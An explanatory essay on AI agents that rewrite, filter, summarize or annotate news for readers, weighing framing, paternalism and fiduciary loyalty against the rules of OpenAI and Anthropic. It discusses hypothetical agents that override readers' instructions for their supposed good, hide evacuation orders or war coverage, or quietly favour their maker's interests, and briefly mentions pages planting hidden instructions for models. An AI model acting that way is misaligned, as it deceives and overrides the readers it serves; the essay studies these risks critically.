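# AI Agents That Rewrite, Filter and Summarize News for Their Readers: Where Loyalty Ends and Paternalism Begins

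## What reader-side agents do to the news

A reader-side agent is AI software that acts for a reader and changes, selects or condenses media before the reader sees it. It may replace a headline, reword an article, summarize a page or hide a post. Editors, search engines and social networks have long shaped what news people see, but they work for a publisher or a platform, whereas a reader-side agent works, at least in principle, for the reader. Most of this software runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can rewrite a page in seconds in whatever style it is instructed to use.

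Readers see the agent's version instead of the original, so they can't easily judge what changed. An edit that spares one reader manufactured alarm may hide the detail that matters most to another.

### One story in five forms

In May 2023 a truck hit security barriers near the White House. NBC's headline began "Driver arrested and Nazi flag seized after truck crashes into security barriers". Boring Report, a news service that used AI to remove sensationalism from headlines, listed the same article as "Truck Crashes Into Security Barriers Near White House". *News website Boring Report is using A.I.* (Prakash, 2023) gives the two headlines as an example. A new headline is the smallest change these agents make, in that NBC's article was still one click away.

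Some agents reword the article itself. *Vigil* (Kang, Noels and De Bie, 2026) presents a browser add-on from Ghent University that underlines loaded language on X and on news pages. If the reader clicks "Rewrite", a language model replaces the passage on the page, and the button changes to "Restore Original". In a report on the truck, such a tool might change "rammed the barriers" to "struck the barriers". The new sentence is calmer but no longer suggests that the driver hit them on purpose, which may have been the most important information in the original.

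A summary leaves out most of the article. A two-sentence summary of the truck story can include the crash, the arrest and perhaps one other detail, so the software has to choose between the flag, the damage and the charge.

An agent can also change a story's position in the feed without changing its text. *Alexandria*, an extension for X, reorders the feed by values that the user picks from a library of 78. *Towards a Humanized Social-Media Ecosystem* (Ameen and Islam, 2025) describes a prototype for Chrome and Edge with sliders for subjects. In its example, a user overwhelmed by politics turns that category down by 70% and sees fewer political posts. Whether the truck story would move down the feed depends on whether the software classifies it as politics, crime or traffic. Anyone judging by Boring Report's headline would choose traffic.

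The fifth option is to leave the original unchanged and add a note. *Verify as You Go* (2026) describes Aletheia, an extension that looks up evidence about a possibly false story and explains in plain language what it found. Vigil attaches a short explanation to each phrase it underlines. The prototype by Ameen and Islam puts an "integrity meter" under a post, showing the estimated probability that the post is false.

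Notes have their own faults. When Kang and colleagues tested Vigil's detector against news articles in which people had marked propaganda techniques, its precision was 0.626, meaning that about three in eight of the labels it assigned were wrong according to the annotators. That was after they had tuned it to avoid false alarms, which made it miss more propaganda. A percentage under a post may also seem more reliable than it is, a risk that Ameen and Islam acknowledge. Still, readers who doubt a note can check it against the text beside it, which they couldn't do if they had only a rewritten version.

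### Why no version is free of framing

Framing is the choice of words and emphasis that changes how people understand a fact without changing the fact. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 in 100 people survive an operation or that 10 in 100 die. Both statements describe the same risk, but the patient's decision will probably depend on which one the surgeon uses.

NBC opened its truck story with the arrest and the flag, framing the event as possible political violence. Boring Report's version made the truck the subject of the sentence and left out the driver, as one would when describing an accident. Every word was accurate, but a reader who saw only that version would probably have guessed wrong about what kind of event it was.

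A headline that restored the flag would still have a frame, because it would again present the flag as what matters. Ten words cannot hold a whole article, so a person or a program has to choose what to include. Even the full text reflects such choices, because the reporter has already decided what to leave out and what to put first and last.

Boring Report told Prakash that it did not claim to remove bias, only "sensationalist language". But its own demonstration, which used an invented headline, shows how easily removing such language can change the meaning as well. It turned "Alien Invasion Imminent: Earth Doomed to Destruction" into "Experts Discuss Possibility of Extraterrestrial Life and Potential Impact on Earth". The new headline omits the invasion, so it is false if the article announced one.

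Some headlines are still worse than others because they are untrue or promise something the article doesn't deliver, and an agent can fix those faults. But it can't present a story without emphasizing something, so a setting labeled "neutral" always reflects somebody's idea of what matters. Kang and colleagues describe Vigil's rewrites as neutralized but equal in meaning to the original. They also say they know of no benchmark for testing the quality of such rewrites, so equal meaning is their aim rather than a finding.

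### Where the software sits and who pays for it

Vigil and Alexandria are browser extensions that readers install. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide for researchers who run experiments with extensions, explains that once a user accepts the permissions, an extension can modify the pages it covers. The platform does not have to agree. A developer told Scientific American that one such feed-changing tool works only on sites open in a browser. Phone apps are technically harder to access.

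The language model is the expensive part. Vigil gives its users four choices: simple pattern matching, a small model inside the browser, a model on the user's own server, or a commercial model in the cloud. With the first two, no text leaves the reader's machine. The in-browser model took a median of 3.4 seconds, compared with 3.9 for the cloud model, though long texts could take it about 16 seconds. A reader with a good laptop can therefore run at least a modest agent without depending on any company's servers. Imbue's Bouncer, by contrast, hides posts on X that match a description in ordinary words, such as "arrogance" or "pessimism", using a model that Imbue runs for now in its own data center. Imbue therefore pays to run the model, and the posts go through its computers.

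Other agents are built into the browser. *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026*, Nic Newman's annual forecast for the Reuters Institute at Oxford, lists several AI browsers that summarize or translate a page on command, including Opera's Neon, the Browser Company's Dia and Perplexity's Comet. Readers may have chosen these browsers for reasons unrelated to news. Google's Chrome carried close to 70% of the world's web traffic in July 2026, according to Wright (2026) in *Anthropic Is Quietly Cutting Google Out of the Equation*, so any function Google builds into it reaches people who never looked for one.

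Other agents are separate apps. Boring Report was free, relied partly on donations and planned a paid version. Huxe, built by former Google engineers, makes an audio briefing from a user's email, interests and the day's top stories. The last group is the platforms' own feeds, such as Google Discover, where the company decides what appears. Advertising funds most of these feeds, and readers may not know that software has processed the news.

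### Whom the agent works for

Who asked for an alteration matters more in judging it than where the software runs. A reader appoints an agent by choosing it, telling it what to do and keeping the power to dismiss it. A platform that rewrites headlines or summarizes articles on its own initiative has no such instructions from the reader. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a news aggregator that people choose to use, such as NewsBreak, and Discover, which shows them stories automatically.

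Whether the missing flag is a mistake depends on what the reader asked for. If the reader told the agent to keep extremist symbols out of the headlines, the agent followed instructions. If the reader asked only for calmer wording, the omission is a mistake, and the reader can correct the instruction or stop using the agent. If a platform makes the same cut for everyone who opens its front page, no reader asked for it, few will notice, and the error reaches all of them at once.

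Readers appoint some agents more fully than others, however. People installed Boring Report knowingly, but its owners set the style and every user got the same headlines, which is closer to subscribing to a newspaper than to hiring an assistant. Even a reader who types "make this calmer" lets the model's maker decide what counts as calm.

Loyalty is an agent's duty to put its user's interests and instructions ahead of its maker's or anyone else's. Adblock Plus, a popular extension that removes ads from web pages, shows what can strain that duty. Since 2011 it has by default let through ads that meet its standards for "acceptable" advertising, and its maker charges large advertisers for the exemption. Users can switch the exemption off. People installed the extension to block ads, and the money comes from advertisers, though a defender can say that the exemption keeps free websites running,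 which users also want.

Paternalism means overriding or bypassing a person's own choice, without consent, for that person's good. An agent would act paternalistically if a reader asked for headlines exactly as published and it softened the one about a murder because the reader had seemed anxious lately. The same softening at the reader's request would be plain service. (The rival theories of both ideas belong to the next section.)

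Real software tends to fall between those two cases. Vigil has an automatic mode that covers each new post as it scrolls into view and uncovers it only after rewriting it, so the reader never sees the original wording first. Kang and colleagues write that every intervention requires action by the user and that one click undoes it. In automatic mode, that action is turning the mode on, perhaps weeks earlier, so the reader has consented to a kind of change but not to each rewrite. The click helps only a reader who suspects that a particular rewrite went wrong.

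Ameen and Islam try to put the trade-off into a formula. For each thing the software could do, it computes a score, and it picks the action with the highest one:

$$\text{score} = \text{usefulness} - \lambda \times \text{intrusion} - \beta \times \text{risk}$$

Usefulness here means how useful the user would find the action, intrusion is how much it reduces the user's control, and risk is the estimated danger of the content or behavior. Risk counts only above a threshold, τ. The weights λ and β set how much intrusion and risk matter, respectively, and users can adjust λ and τ.

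Suppose, for illustration, that hiding a post scores 0.6 for usefulness and 0.5 for intrusion, that adding a note scores 0.5 and 0.1, and that the risk stays below the threshold. With λ at 0.1, hiding scores higher, by 0.55 to 0.49. With λ at 1, the note scores higher, by 0.4 to 0.1. The same post is therefore treated differently depending on how much its reader minds interference, which seems right. However, the formula does not include a way to measure intrusion, and in the accompanying pseudocode λ multiplies usefulness instead, so the same slider would have a different effect. Ameen and Islam had not yet run a user study. Their prototype also includes a rewriter, but it changes only drafts the user is about to post, not other people's posts.

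### From ad blockers to "liquid content"

Ad blockers were the forerunners of reader-side news agents. From the early 2000s they removed whole elements of a page, mostly by checking them against lists that volunteers maintained, but left the wording of articles alone. Later extensions such as NewsGuard's added trustworthiness ratings for news sites, also without changing the text.

Boring Report, an app launched by two engineers in New York in March 2023, used OpenAI's software to write its headlines and summaries. No human checked them before publication, and the owners reviewed one only if a reader pointed out an egregious error. The app linked to the original articles, and by that May it had ranked among the five most downloaded apps in its section of Apple's store. Artifact, a news app from the founders of Instagram, began rewriting clickbait headlines the same year.

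In 2025 browser makers began offering such agents, though not all of them did. Vivaldi (2025), a small competitor of Chrome, announced that it would not turn "the joy of exploring into inactive spectatorship". That objection has some force against software that reads pages for people, but much less against software that adds a note in the margin, which gives the reader more to think about.

OpenAI launched its own browser, Atlas, in October 2025 and gave up on it nine months later. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) describes this as a reorganization rather than a retreat, because the browsing functions moved into the ChatGPT desktop app. In August 2026, the month OpenAI had scheduled for Atlas's shutdown, Anthropic added a browser to its Claude desktop app. Both companies were now putting the browser inside the chatbot app, whereas chatbots had started out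 as a side panel in the browser.

Gem, an experiment from that summer, went further. *This AI Browser Is Building the Front End for the Dead Internet* (Dellinger, 2026) describes how it uses a Google model to put a new design over any website at the user's request, so that Facebook can look like a punk zine. Dellinger strongly disliked it because a website used to be a space its owner had shaped.

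This leads to what Newman calls "liquid content", stories with no fixed form that change with the viewer's situation, location or requests. Tobitt (2026), in *Claude's ability to remix 'liquid content' is 'serious challenge for news media'*, reports a talk Newman gave in London in July 2026. Newman had asked Claude about that summer's British heatwaves and received questions and answers, graphs that could be filtered by region, and the official weather warnings. Newman's other example was ChatGPT Pulse, which uses a user's past chats and connected apps, such as a calendar, to prepare a morning digest without being asked that day. Three-quarters of the 280 news executives Newman surveyed at the end of 2025 expected such tools to have a large or very large effect on their industry.

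Newman was speaking to publishers, who stand to lose visitors and control over how their work looks, but the change affects readers differently. The Reuters Institute's *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI* contrasts platforms, which ranked and distributed articles, with an AI intermediary that interprets an article and composes something new, perhaps from one or two sentences out of 2,000 words. Bad ranking leaves an article intact for anyone who finds it, but a reader given a bad recomposition may not know that anything is missing.

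### How many people get news this way

The best current figures cover only standalone chatbots, not extensions or the AI answers on search pages. In the 2026 Digital News Report, a survey of about 97,500 people in 48 countries and territories, 10% had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7% a year earlier. The share doubled to 14% in South Korea and to 12% in Greece. It did not grow in the United States, France, Germany or Britain, and was lowest in Britain, at 4%.

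The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that only 1% of respondents called AI their main source of news. The youngest group used it most, at 17%, compared with 5% of the oldest. Use was also above average among people very far to the left (16%) and right (15%), apparently because they follow the news more closely.

These people most often use a chatbot to ask follow-up questions about the news (42%), not to rewrite it. But 34% have it summarize news, 30% have it make news easier to understand, and 33% ask it whether a source is reliable, which amounts to asking for a note. By these figures, roughly three adults in a hundred have a chatbot summarize the news, a small group but probably already much larger than the audience for experimental extensions.

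Chatbot users are more likely than other people to trust news from a chatbot (44% against 17%). Among those who use chatbots for news, 42% say they always or often click through to the original source, but this figure depends on their memory and perhaps on their wish to look conscientious. Even if the figure is accurate, more than half do not usually look at the article behind the answer, although many of them may see the same story elsewhere because they follow the news unusually closely.

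## Deciding whose standard of "misleading" applies

Readers who see only the agent's version depend on someone's idea of what would mislead them. Boring Report treated the Nazi flag as sensationalism, but many readers would say that leaving it out made the headline misleading. A designer could settle such disagreements by following the reader's instruction, what the reader would want on reflection, the judgment of the agent or its maker, a standard that opposing political groups accept, or what the publisher meant. These five standards often lead to the same answer. If a headline announces a cure for cancer and the article describes an experiment on mice, hardly anyone would defend the headline. The standards differ over tone, emphasis and politics, which are mostly what these agents change.

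### Five possible standards

The main reason to follow readers' instructions is that they know things about themselves that nobody else does. Someone recovering from an assault may want crime reports without descriptions of the violence, and no editor could guess that. They can also find out within days whether the setting helps, and change it if it doesn't. But an instruction covers only what the reader had in mind when giving it. A reader who asks for less alarming news probably isn't thinking of evacuation orders.

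The agent could instead aim for what the reader would want after thinking it over. If a reader opens celebrity gossip every night but complains every morning about the wasted time, the complaint may be the better guide. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, distinguishes correcting people by a standard within their own point of view, which includes their "true" or "ideal" self, from correcting them by a wholly external standard. Hiding the gossip because the reader regrets reading it would be internal paternalism, while hiding it on the grounds that gossip is worthless would be external.

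The agent hears only from the actual reader, so it has to guess what the reader's ideal self would want. Suppose the reader has a brother in the army, and the agent concludes from a few remarks about poor sleep that the reader would be happier without war coverage. It would then hide the subject the reader most needs to follow, based on a preference the reader never had.

There are good reasons to rely on the agent's own judgment, or its maker's. Readers can't give instructions about an article they haven't read, whereas the agent has already processed it and can compare the headline with the text in a second or two. Somebody also has to choose the defaults. But if a company's browser softened a headline about a lawsuit against that company, readers couldn't know why, even if the new wording were fairer. Even without a conflict of interest, a company that chooses between "estate tax" and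 "death tax" chooses for all its users at once. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, gives a similar reason for not training models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. That would leave OpenAI "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, wants no single party to decide what counts as misleading. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes "maximum equal approval" for answers on controversial topics. As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and approval rates should be equal across sides. Stray argues that accuracy alone is not enough, because one can deceive people using only true facts. Stray also argues that a machine can't aim to have no effect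 on beliefs, because it would then have to lie to stop people from changing their minds.

Suppose 80% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans consider one wording of a headline fair, while 60% of each party consider another fair. The first has the higher average, 65% against 60%, but the second meets Stray's condition. Applying the condition literally would also mean choosing a wording that 40% of each party consider fair over one that 90% and 85% do, so a designer would have to allow small gaps between the parties.

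A harder problem arises when one side rejects a fact. If officials have certified an election and half of the losing party still disputes the result, a headline that names the winner will get unequal approval from the two sides. "Dispute over result continues" might do better on Stray's measure, but it doesn't tell readers who won. The standard works for choosing among accurate wordings, but accuracy has to be established some other way. Applying the standard also requires identifying the sides, which is easy enough for a national tax bill but much harder for a quarrel over a new mosque or a bus lane.

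The publisher's intent matters most to people who want to know what a particular newspaper said. Someone comparing how two papers covered a strike can't see the difference if an agent makes both sound the same. Deferring to intent also protects satire, which an agent could turn into a serious false statement by "correcting" it. The standard fails with clickbait. A publisher who leaves a mayor's name out of a headline to get clicks intends the confusion, so an agent that defers to that intent serves the publisher rather than the reader.

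### When an edit counts as paternalism

Four of these standards allow an agent to depart from what the reader asked for. Whether doing so is paternalistic depends on the motive and on consent. Gerald Dworkin, who has written on the subject since the early 1970s, gives three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. X acts paternalistically toward Y by doing or omitting something when:

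1. it interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X does it without Y's consent;
3. X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare, or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

Softening headlines at the reader's request does not meet the second condition. A platform that softens them because advertisers dislike grim stories does not meet the third, so it is disloyal rather than paternalistic, and readers have more reason to resent disloyalty. Real companies will usually have mixed motives, since keeping readers calm may also keep them paying, and Dworkin wonders whether the word "only" in the third condition is too strict.

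Dworkin calls the first condition the trickiest. Lying clearly interferes with autonomy, and so does withholding information that a person has a right to have. Whether anyone has a right to a newspaper's exact headline is debatable, particularly when the original is one click away. But readers do seem entitled to know when the words they are reading are not the newspaper's. An agent that silently replaces a headline and keeps the newspaper's typeface misleads them about who wrote it, even if the new wording is accurate. Ben-Moshe's broader definition counts interference with a person's decision-making and covers acts that are merely indifferent to the person's values. Under that definition, an unrequested edit made for readers' good is paternalistic even if nobody would have objected.

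Paternalism can be soft or hard. Dworkin explains the soft form with John Stuart Mill's example of a person about to cross a damaged bridge. If shouting a warning is impossible, a soft paternalist would hold the person back long enough to find out whether they know about the damage. If they know and still want to cross, the soft paternalist lets them go, but a hard paternalist may keep holding them. A soft paternalist news agent could interrupt a reader who has turned off weather stories to say that a flood warning covers their street. After one warning, it would go back to following the setting.

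Paternalism can also be weak or strong. In Dworkin's terms, a weak paternalist corrects mistakes about facts but not values. She interferes only when people choose means that will defeat their own ends, as when someone who values safety over convenience neglects to wear a seat belt. A strong paternalist also overrides ends that seem mistaken, such as preferring the wind in one's hair to a motorcycle helmet. If a reader wants to understand the budget and relies on a site that invents quotations, an agent that flags the inventions helps with the reader's own end. If the reader wants to be entertained and doesn't much care about the budget, an agent that inserts budget news anyway overrides that end.

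Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized "nudges", would reply that someone has to arrange the options in some order. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, so it might as well be fruit. The argument also applies to headlines, since every headline frames its story. But although it shows that influence is unavoidable, it doesn't show that hiding it is acceptable. Dworkin distinguishes three kinds of nudges: those people can see, those whose purpose they can also see, and those whose workings someone has explained to them. A label such as "reworded to be calmer" would put an edit in the second group.

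Designers may fear that such a label would spoil the effect. Dworkin cites a 2014 study by Loewenstein and colleagues on end-of-life care, in which a default still influenced people who had learned that it was chosen because defaults usually work. End-of-life care differs from news, but the result suggests that an edit may not have to be hidden to help. Dworkin also considers a test that transfers easily to software, under which a nudge limits a person's autonomy if learning of it would lead the person to reject it, so that it stopped working.

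Asking people whether an edit is manipulative is a less reliable test. In experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum that Dworkin describes, people on the left supported nudges when the examples served a liberal agenda and opposed them when the examples served a conservative one. People on the right did the reverse in almost every case. A developer who wants honest reactions to a kind of edit should therefore show the same people examples that favor each side.

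### Controlling information so that people believe more truths

The philosopher Alvin Goldman coined the term "epistemic paternalism" in a 1991 article. It means controlling the information people get, without asking them, so that they will believe more truths. Goldman's central example is the courtroom, where a judge may keep a defendant's earlier crimes from the jury because jurors would give them too much weight. The jurors know less but may reach more accurate verdicts. Goldman argued that a rule requiring good reasoners to use all the available evidence does not oblige anyone else to supply all of it.

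Goldman defended the practice only in some circumstances, depending largely on how expert the controller is, how it selects information, who the audience is, and whether the audience can get the same information another way. The last condition matters for news agents because hiding a story in one app does little harm if the reader also listens to the radio, but a great deal if the agent processes everything the reader sees.

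Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij went further in the book *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013), arguing that offering people help with their biases is not enough. People are overconfident, so they readily see bias in others but seldom in themselves, and they turn down remedies they think they don't need. Someone may therefore have to impose the help. Ahlstrom-Vij sets two conditions for doing so. There must be no moral or other non-epistemic reasons against the interference, and the evidence must make it highly likely that the interference will leave some people better informed and nobody worse informed.

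Few edits to mass news would meet the second condition. Removing the flag from the truck headline, for example, might correct some readers' fears but would mislead others. An agent's default reaches readers with very different knowledge and needs, whereas a courtroom judge rules on one question for twelve people who hear the same case. The default will therefore almost always make some readers worse off. Personalized editing could avoid this if the agent knew what each reader already believed, but the agent would have to collect a lot of information about them.

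Overconfidence also affects the people who decide what others see, but courts have safeguards against it. Lawyers for both sides argue over what the jury may hear, a transcript records the ruling, and a higher court can reverse it. When software drops a paragraph from a news story, nobody argues for keeping it. Another objection is that readers want more from news than true beliefs. People who never see a slanted story may get worse at recognizing one, and many would rather make up their own minds, even if they are sometimes wrong.

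Some philosophers still find epistemic paternalism acceptable online. Clinton Castro, Adam Pham and Alan Rubel argued in 2020 that a change Facebook had made to combat fake news was morally permissible, partly because users can cut themselves off from information without noticing what they are missing. The argument is more persuasive for a company that must rank posts somehow than for an agent working for one reader, because the agent can ask what that reader wants.

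### Loyalty and its limits

Many writers on AI agents would start from loyalty instead, and ask whose side the software is on. Engineers have long called browsers "user agents", and *Web User Agents* (2026), a draft note from the web standards body W3C, holds that each one serves its user and owes that user duties. The note also covers other intermediaries between people and the web, so it would presumably include reader-side agents. Robin Berjon had made the case in "The Fiduciary Duties of User Agents" (2021). A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must by law put another person's interests first. Berjon derived duties of protection, discretion, honesty and loyalty. The duty of loyalty requires a browser to favor its user even over the company that made it.

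According to the W3C, browsers stay trustworthy partly because users can switch browsers for free and because researchers examine them and publicize hostile behavior. Neither safeguard works as well for an agent that rewrites text. A researcher can record where a browser sends data, but would need to see many readers' screens to show that an agent softens stories about one company more than another.

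The common law already treats every agency relationship as fiduciary, without first examining its facts, as DeMott explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*. But software, unlike a human agent, is not a legal person, so any duty would have to fall on the companies that make or deploy it. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that fiduciary duties allow people to trust a lawyer or broker they can't fully supervise. Erickson (2026) compares conversational AI with lawyers, surgeons and investment managers, and wants it held to a standard of care that matches its access to people's private lives.

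Proposals for such duties multiplied in 2026. *Designing Loyalty*, an August brief from Stanford by Genasci Smith, Wu and King, addresses agents with conflicts of interest. According to Forkast, it argues that users can't see such conflicts, as when an agent secretly favors certain sellers, so disclosure rules fail to protect them. The brief proposes a duty to act in the user's sole interest. In June, Senator Mark Warner had released a discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act with fiduciary-style duties that users could not waive. A news app could not then use its terms of service to avoid its duty.

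Earlier proposals of this kind concerned data. In "A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law" (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argued that companies should not use people's data, or design their products, in ways that conflict with the interests of those who trust them. In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized a related proposal by Jack Balkin, arguing that a company that depends on targeted advertising cannot be loyal to its users while its directors owe loyalty to shareholders.

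In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks gives a different reason why that proposal never took hold in law. Fiduciary law requires a defined purpose, real delegation from the user, and the kind of trust that leaves a person vulnerable, and digital platforms lack all three. Marks considers AI systems that companies market as advisors or therapists better candidates. By this reasoning, an extension that someone installs to tone down loaded language could plausibly be a fiduciary, but Google Discover could not.

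LPE Project's *When All You Have Is a Fiduciary* finds the fiduciary analogy strongest where a company holds something of value for someone else, as a trustee holds money. Personal data resembles money held in trust, but a choice of news stories does not, because there is no balance to check.

Other writers care less about legal duties than about who controls the software. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) classify intermediaries by whether they represent one party or go between several, whose interests they advance, and how far they shape the relationship. They expect large companies to build "platform agents" that go between users and websites for the company's benefit. An agent that browses for its users also controls how information reaches them, which enables "pervasive editorializing" that would probably change their beliefs and desires over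 time. Their alternative is an "agent advocate" that acts only for its user and runs on the user's own machine or in an encrypted private cloud.

Kapoor and colleagues raise several objections themselves. People may prefer the platforms' agents because they are convenient, and a company that starts out building advocates has the same incentive to change course later. No one has solved the technical problem of making an agent reliably loyal. They answer that control is a matter of degree, and that moving toward the advocate end of the spectrum is worthwhile even if no one reaches it. Vigil's in-browser model already goes part of the way.

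Seth Lazar had applied the idea to feeds in a 2024 paper with Luke Thorburn and others, "The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation". Existing recommenders infer what people want from their clicks, which requires surveillance and treats impulses as preferences. A language model could instead find articles that match the values users describe in their own words. The paper acknowledges unsolved problems, including cost and pages that carry hidden instructions for the model. It also assumes people can describe their values well enough for software to act on them.

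None of these proposals covers what a loyal agent should do when the reader's instruction and interests seem to conflict. Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries because they have knowledge that their clients lack, and clients pay them to use it. Their professions have had to work out where their judgment should give way to the client's. Clients decide whether to settle a case, and patients decide whether to have an operation. The lawyer generally chooses the arguments, and the surgeon chooses the instruments. Doctors who once hid a fatal diagnosis from a patient were paternalistic, even though they were often loyal.

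A fiduciary duty would therefore stop a browser from softening stories about its own maker, but it would not stop an agent from hiding news of a war from an anxious reader for the reader's own good. "Best interests" are also harder to define in news than in medicine. Patients mostly want to recover, whereas some readers want to be well informed, others want to stay calm, and many want both.

### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules say

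Most reader-side agents use another company's model, so that company's rules affect what they do. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of its rulebook, which has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

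Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes new text on the conflict between what users ask for and what they might want on reflection. The passage says that a model that only follows literal instructions fails in cases its users did not anticipate, but that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". If a user might regret an angry email, the model can raise the point, but it should not treat its forecast of the user's second thoughts "as a decision the user has already made". This is close to soft paternalism and leaves little room for moralizing, since the model may warn users but must leave the decision to them.

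*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on politics, the model may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively, and that it should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, so these are aims rather than descriptions of behavior. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about an earlier revision, had already endorsed the idea that AI should let people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions.

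Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025), a developer's instructions outrank a user's, so if a news app's developer sets a house style, a reader who asks for something else may not get it. Mowshowitz finds this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the new version. In the 2025 version, OpenAI also promises "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information", and Mowshowitz reports that these red-line principles have not changed either. That promise covers OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages outside developers to keep it but does not require them to, so a headline extension built on the same model could bury an evacuation order without breaking OpenAI's rules.

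Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, but the two documents are fairly similar on these questions. Under the constitution, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and avoid lecturing or moralizing when nobody asked for it. On contested political subjects, it should by default give balanced information, prefer neutral to loaded terms and keep its opinions to itself.

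The constitution sets a stricter standard of honesty than most codes do. Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and it should not create a false impression through selective emphasis or misleading framing, even when every statement is true. Arguing one side at a user's request does not count as lying, because both Claude and the user know the argument is one-sided. The constitution also directs Claude to give basic safety information when life is at risk, even if the business deploying it has instructed otherwise. An agent that followed this rule would not filter out the evacuation order, even in another company's app.

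### Three requests, five standards

The table gives the most likely result under each standard for three hypothetical readers. The first is near a wildfire and has asked the agent to "make the news less alarming". The local paper's headline is "Flee now: deadly inferno races toward Cedar Valley", and the article says that the county has ordered Zone 4 to leave by 6 p.m. The second reader has asked for "only my party's angle" on a tax bill. The third has asked for nothing and is using a browser with a built-in model.

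| Standard | "Less alarming", during an evacuation | "Only my party's angle" | No request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's instruction | Calmer wording; the order may disappear if the agent is too literal | A one-sided digest | The page as it is |
| Reader on reflection | The order first, in plain words | Depends on why the reader asked | Unknown; perhaps a fix for obvious clickbait |
| Agent's or maker's judgment | The order first, perhaps with the frightening words left in | The digest, perhaps with the other side added | Whatever the maker prefers |
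| Opposing groups | Any accurate wording | Acceptable only with a label saying whose view it is | Wording both sides call fair |
| Publisher's intent | The original headline, "inferno" included | Party outlets' articles unaltered; no slant added to neutral reports | The page as published |

Autonomy and safety mostly don't conflict in the evacuation case. The reader asked for a change in tone, and "County orders Zone 4 to leave by 6 p.m." is calmer than the original and more useful, because it gives the place and the deadline. An agent would drop the order only if it took "less alarming" to mean "fewer alarming facts". The two do conflict if the reader has explicitly said "not even evacuation orders". A soft paternalist would show the order once, ask whether the reader wants such warnings in future, and respect the answer. Goldman's question about other channels matters here, because obeying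 the reader is easier to defend if official alerts still reach their phone.

The partisan request is harder because the reader means what they say. Adding the opposing view anyway would override the reader's goal, which is strong paternalism. The reader could reasonably object, since they might be preparing for a party meeting or might already have read the other side. Still, the request covers the angle, not the facts. If the party says that the bill cuts everyone's taxes when it raises some people's, the agent should attribute the claim to the party and mention the error. It can select articles from party-aligned outlets, but rewriting a neutral wire report to sound partisan would misrepresent what the reporter wrote. One line offering the other side's main argument seems harmless the first time, but if repeated daily it becomes the moralizing that both companies' rules discourage.

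If the reader hasn't asked for changes, an edit made without their knowledge and only for their own good is probably paternalism in Dworkin's sense, and one made for any other reason is worse. Silence is weak evidence that the reader wants anything changed, so the agent should leave the publisher's version as it is. A search engine that answers questions in its own words can't do that, because it has to write something. Stray's standard is the best available for such answers on contested topics, once the facts are settled.

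### A procedure for designers

The five standards need not compete for the same job. The reader's instruction should decide whether to edit and in what direction, and the others can fill in what the instruction leaves open. In order:

1. Establish who asked for the change. If the reader did not, leave the text as published and at most add a note or offer an edit.
2. Work out what the instruction is for. If two readings would produce pages that differ in substance, ask the reader once and remember the answer.
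3. List the core facts, meaning the checkable statements without which the report would no longer describe the same event, and add any urgent safety information. Keep all of these whatever style the reader has chosen. If the reader has explicitly excluded one, confirm that once and then comply.
4. Where a headline and its article disagree about a fact, follow the article, unless there is good evidence that the article itself is wrong.
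5. Where the instruction leaves a choice between accurate but politically loaded wordings, use the one that people on both sides would most nearly equally call fair. A reader who has asked for one side's view has already made this choice.
6. Check whether the maker, its advertisers or its partners have a stake in the story. If they do, show the original next to the edited version.
7. Label the edit, give the reason in a few words and keep the original one click away.
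8. Ask a sample of readers, after showing them both versions, whether they would have wanted the change. Include edits that favor each party. Stop making by default any kind of edit that many of them reject.

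## Correcting a misleading headline

A headline misleads when it makes people believe something the article doesn't support. Headlines are the easiest part of the news for an agent to correct, because the evidence is usually one click away. They are probably also the part most worth correcting, because many people read nothing else. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) cites an estimate that 59% of links shared on Twitter were never clicked, and a study of 35 million Facebook posts in which people shared about three-quarters of news links without opening them first.

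The procedure below is for readers who have asked for something like "fix clickbait".

### Comparing a headline with its article

1. Read the whole article, and record the headline and the time. Publishers often change headlines after publication, so the fault may already be gone.
2. List what the headline asserts. Then list what most readers would infer from it.
3. Look for each item in the article, and mark it as supported, contradicted or absent.
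4. Name the fault. If there isn't one, leave the headline alone.
5. Choose the mildest remedy that would keep someone who reads only the headline from believing something false.
6. If the remedy is a new headline, put it through steps 2 and 3 as well. (A reworded article needs the same check, sentence by sentence.)
7. Tell the reader what changed and why, and keep the original one tap away.

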